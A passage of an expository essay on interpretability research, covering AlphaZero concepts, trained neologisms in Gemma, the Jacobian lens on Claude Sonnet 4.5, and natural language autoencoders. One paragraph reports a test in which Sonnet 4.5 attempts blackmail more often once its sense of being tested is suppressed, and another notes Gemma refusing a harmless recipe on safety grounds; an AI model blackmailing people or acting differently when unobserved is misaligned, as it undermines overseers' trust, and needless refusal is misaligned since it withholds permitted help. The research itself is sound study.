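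Whether the players learned more than the rule they can state matters to someone who wants to know what AlphaZero represents. To find out, researchers could ask each player to write down the rule they had learned, then look for positions in which that rule and $v$ disagree. If the players' choices still followed $v$, they would have picked up more than their stated rule. The grandmasters' scores measure only how well people can imitate the network's choices. Researchers can do much more with the addition network, because they can write down the feature and calculate what it will do for any pair of numbers.

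### Do stronger networks become clearer or stranger?

Chris Olah has conjectured that the answer depends on how a network's ability compares with people's. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported in 2019 that Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because their abstractions are confused. Olah expected the abstractions to become crisp and recognisable near human ability, then increasingly alien beyond it.

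The addition network went through something like the change from confused to crisp. While it relied on memorised answers, its weights had no simple description. As it learned to handle new sums, they became concentrated in a few frequencies. AlphaZero also came to resemble people as it improved. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that it quickly learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training, and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Results from other kinds of network are mixed. Better training made an image network rely less on small local details, and more capable language models are more likely to have a consistent direction for truth. However, a language model's size made little difference to how well its groupings matched human categories.

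The evidence for the alien stage is weaker. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, at four depths in the network's 18 layers. The best probes were about 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

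But the comparison was between layers of one network, not between weaker and stronger networks. A late layer has to select a move, and it can discard information about the position that is no longer needed. For the same reason, an image network that names objects loses their pose by its output layer, even though the names are familiar human concepts. Probes may also do well on early layers partly because those layers are close to the raw description of the board, from which a probe can compute some concepts directly.

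Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. With their best method, accuracy for knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 84% to 72%. They take this as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning concepts. The drop does show that the probes depended partly on features of ordinary chess. But the researchers had trained the probes on ordinary positions, so the problem could be in the probes rather than the network. Training new probes on Chess960 didn't resolve this, because the collection had only 40 positions for each concept.

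The AlphaZero study can't answer the question either, because it selected concepts that another network could learn from examples. These are probably also among the easiest for people to learn. The 97.6% that failed the test may have been mostly noise, or may have included AlphaZero's most alien concepts.

A direct test would compare versions of one chess program, from beginner to superhuman, and measure how much each version's choice of moves depends on concepts that players can name. If Olah is right, that share should rise until the program reaches the level of the best players and then fall. A fall would not prove that people can't understand the stronger versions, because the multiplication network also looked alien until someone arranged its numbers in a different order.

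## Can a language model put its own distinctions into words?

AlphaZero produces only moves, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples. A language model produces text, so researchers can also ask it questions, but it has to answer in words that people developed for their own distinctions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models therefore need new words, or neologisms.

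They expect even concepts that models and people seem to share to differ on closer inspection. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name such as "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit's distinction probably isn't quite the human one.

One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in ordinary words can do the same job. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be as awkward as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This defends new words as convenient rather than indispensable, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also acknowledge that having a word for a distinction is not the same as understanding it.

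### Training a new word

Their method adds a token $w$ to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the vector $E_w$. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the new word, a response $y_c$ that shows the wanted behaviour and a response $y_r$ that does not. Training looks for

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

where the loss $L$ falls as the model gives $y_c$ a higher probability, both on its own and relative to $y_r$. This resembles the way an attacker makes an adversarial picture, with the word's vector in place of the pixels. The model's weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

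The first experiments used a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights. When the researchers added "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" to an instruction, Gemma wrote answers that were too short. The researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained that word on answers of the right length. Gemma never met the length limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

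Another new word was meant to make repeated answers more varied. The researchers tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds the right number within ten guesses with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.69$$

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly raised that chance.

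While these two words convey a human concept to the model, a third was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word, "good$_M$", on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good$_M$", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good$_M$", it refused on safety grounds, although the training had never included "not". Gemma gave the first kind of response an average rating of 3.8 and the second kind 3.2.

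The refusal fits Gemma's ratings, since Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. But the researchers could have learned that by reading the scores. People can use the new word to ask for what Gemma rates highly, but they don't learn from the word what that is.

### Asking what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model itself. They trained a new word on one-sentence answers, using a newer Gemma with 4 billion weights, then asked it for synonyms. One of the synonyms was "lack", which seemed wrong. They tried it anyway, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Since the training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, "lack" closed

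$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} \approx 65\%$$

of the gap. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new token. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people see it as unrelated, but it has a similar effect on models. That may overstate the difference between people and models, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short.

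Plug-in evaluation replaces the new word with a description and measures the effect. To produce longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap that each version closed.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
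| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but a description can score well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, to misspell words or to refuse. With this instruction, Gemma gave a different kind of wrong answer from those in the training data. Its answers averaged about 9.3 on a ten-point scale of wrongness, while the training answers averaged 7.6.

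An apt description can also fail the test. For the word trained on long answers, Gemma's synonyms included "detailed" and "lengthy", which people would accept. But asking for a "detailed" answer made the answers slightly shorter than usual, and asking for a "lengthy" one closed only 13% of the gap.

Each new word started with the embedding of an ordinary word, and some of Gemma's synonyms may reflect that original word rather than what training added to it. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

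The long descriptions have another weakness, because Gemini could see how Gemma wrote as well as what it said about the new word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini relied on the writing itself in the case of "like", which Gemma may simply have used more often in its answers. The same could apply to short or wrong answers, since an observer can see that a reply is short even if it contains no useful definition.

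People had specified all seven behaviours in advance. The researchers also trained a word for a less familiar distinction, responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that a model can learn to follow a distinction with no everyday name, but not that it can explain the distinction. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, Hewitt writes that nobody has yet worked out when such self-descriptions succeed, and asks whether they are less likely to succeed for behaviours less closely tied to particular words.

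### Words the model is ready to produce

Researchers can also look for words inside the model without asking it anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which they tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each token of a text, a language model keeps a vector of activity that every layer reads and adds to. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be this vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens measures how a small change to it would affect the final layer's vector at the same token and later ones, averaged over positions in a thousand texts:

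$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The model already has a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies $J_\ell$ and then this matrix to the activity in a middle layer:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)$$

where "norm" rescales the vector. The highest scores give a list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

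The average matters because activity can raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "eight" by 3 in one of 1,000 texts, which is about spiders, and has no effect in the other 999. Its average effect on "eight" is 0.003. Another direction that raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in every text has an average effect of 0.5, so the lens associates it with "spider".

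For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" direction for activity along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

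### A small share of the activity

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these word directions can rebuild. They usually allow at most 25 directions at once, each with a strength of zero or more. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activity, but it has a large influence on some tasks. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers split the activity for that step's concept into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but 6% when the researchers held the J-space at its original values.

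To see which tasks depend on the J-space, researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token over a range of Sonnet 4.5's layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the test wouldn't merely block its answers. The model could still judge whether a text was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer stated in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its mathematics worsened much less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could use the written steps instead of the J-space.

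A model can use the same information through the J-space for one task and outside it for another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, including speech. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and note that it lacks the recurrent loops the theory describes in the brain. The model's ability to report J-space contents is also weak evidence for the comparison, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The results on reasoning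 are more informative because the method doesn't guarantee them.

### Readable words, unfamiliar distinctions

The lens always returns words from the model's vocabulary, so its output is easy to read, but readers can easily misinterpret it. It can also miss a distinction that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where the model broke its lines, because for that it used the line length in a form the lens didn't show.

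A distinction with no name could be even harder to find than a named one such as line length, because the standard lens has directions only for single tokens. Phrases need an extension of the method. There is some evidence that the restriction to single tokens matters. In the earlier part of the range where the J-space is active, the next layer amplified some sparse autoencoder latents more strongly than it did the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these latents may be closer to what the model uses.

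A failed swap is also hard to interpret. Swapping one number word for another often didn't change the answer in tests that applied different operations to the same number. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "three" may not line up with the direction for the word "three". In the second case, the concept would be familiar, but the lens's direction for it would be slightly off.

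The opposite mistake is to assume that a familiar word shown by the lens names exactly what the model is representing. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed many animal words, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the list. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category the animals share, rather than dozens of animals individually. When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read showed up at any one point.

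The lens could also show an unnamed distinction as a list of ordinary words. Suppose a model has a direction for things that an agency photographs and tags, and that this direction slightly raises the scores for "horse", "label" and "yellow". The lens would list those three words, and a reader might take the first one as the direction's meaning. The ordinary English word "lack" is a real example of this problem. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Gemma responded to it with a terse style that an explicit request for a one-sentence answer didn't produce.

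Experiments can support an interpretation of the words the lens shows. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and related words reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from none in 180 runs to 13. The directions therefore affect how the model treats the scenario, but they could stand for a wider distinction that overlaps with the human idea of a test, such as whether a text looks artificial.

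### Models trained to describe activity

A description several sentences long might avoid the limits of single words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, called an oracle, to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned a game in which it gave hints about a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle identified the word and the aim of the game. More varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

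A correct answer may still reveal little about the model under study. If the model's activity retains enough of the conversation, an oracle could reconstruct the hints and guess "tree" as a human player would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for it by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activity. On some tasks, descriptions of the activity seemed to add nothing beyond the text.

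Oracles also need training questions with known answers, which limits them to things researchers can already label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of English in place of the latents. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activity $h$ into a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity as $\hat h$. The two train together, and the verbalizer earns a reward when the reconstruction is close. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

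$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Copies of the original model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training the verbalizer on summaries of texts written by Claude. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier style helped keep the descriptions readable.

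The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers also tested a description of a planned rhyme by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words. They reconstructed the model's activity from each version of the description and added the difference to its actual activity. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

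The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens rather than on single claims, and they check important findings by other methods.

### What reconstruction can and cannot check

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activity. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a cow in a field" for every text about horses and "a horse in a field" for every text about cows. Because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, it could learn the reversed meanings and rebuild the activity perfectly from false descriptions.

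The initial training on summaries makes such a reversal unlikely for horses and cows, but it offers less protection for distinctions that don't appear in the summaries. For those, the verbalizer could start using a phrase whose meaning only the reconstructor has learned, and the style penalty would not prevent this as long as the phrase was ordinary English.

Interventions help, but Šekrst and Geld point out that their results can be interpreted in several ways. If editing the model's internal activity for a description of a reward changes its choice, that activity affects the choice. The activity could still be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one answer.

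Descriptions can also score well by copying the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a verbalizer the activity from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions then quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so much of a high score can evidently come from repeating the text. According to the paper, the copying is not a major problem at present, because the 12-token version did at least as well on most other tests.

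The score also reveals little about what a description leaves out. At a score of 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation in the model's activity. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation, yet many answers depend on it. These figures come from different experiments, but together they show that a description could omit something important and still reconstruct most of the activity. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer and reconstructor trained for one model lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. They are therefore convenient to reuse, but the score might hardly change if they failed to describe what the fine-tuning had added.

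The reconstruction objective allows a verbalizer to describe a distinction that its training text never describes. It could combine familiar words in a new way, as "blue square" combines two. However, the successes above concern things people can already name, such as a secret word, a planned rhyme or a user's native language.

A harder test would use a made-up rule for sorting texts. Researchers could train a model to follow the rule from examples alone, and keep any statement of the rule out of the verbalizer's training. They would then ask people to sort new texts as the model does, giving one group the verbalizer's descriptions and a control group only the texts from which the descriptions came. If the first group did better, the descriptions would have conveyed something about the rule that people couldn't easily work out from the texts. Good reconstruction doesn't show this, because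 the reconstructor may understand a phrase that people don't.
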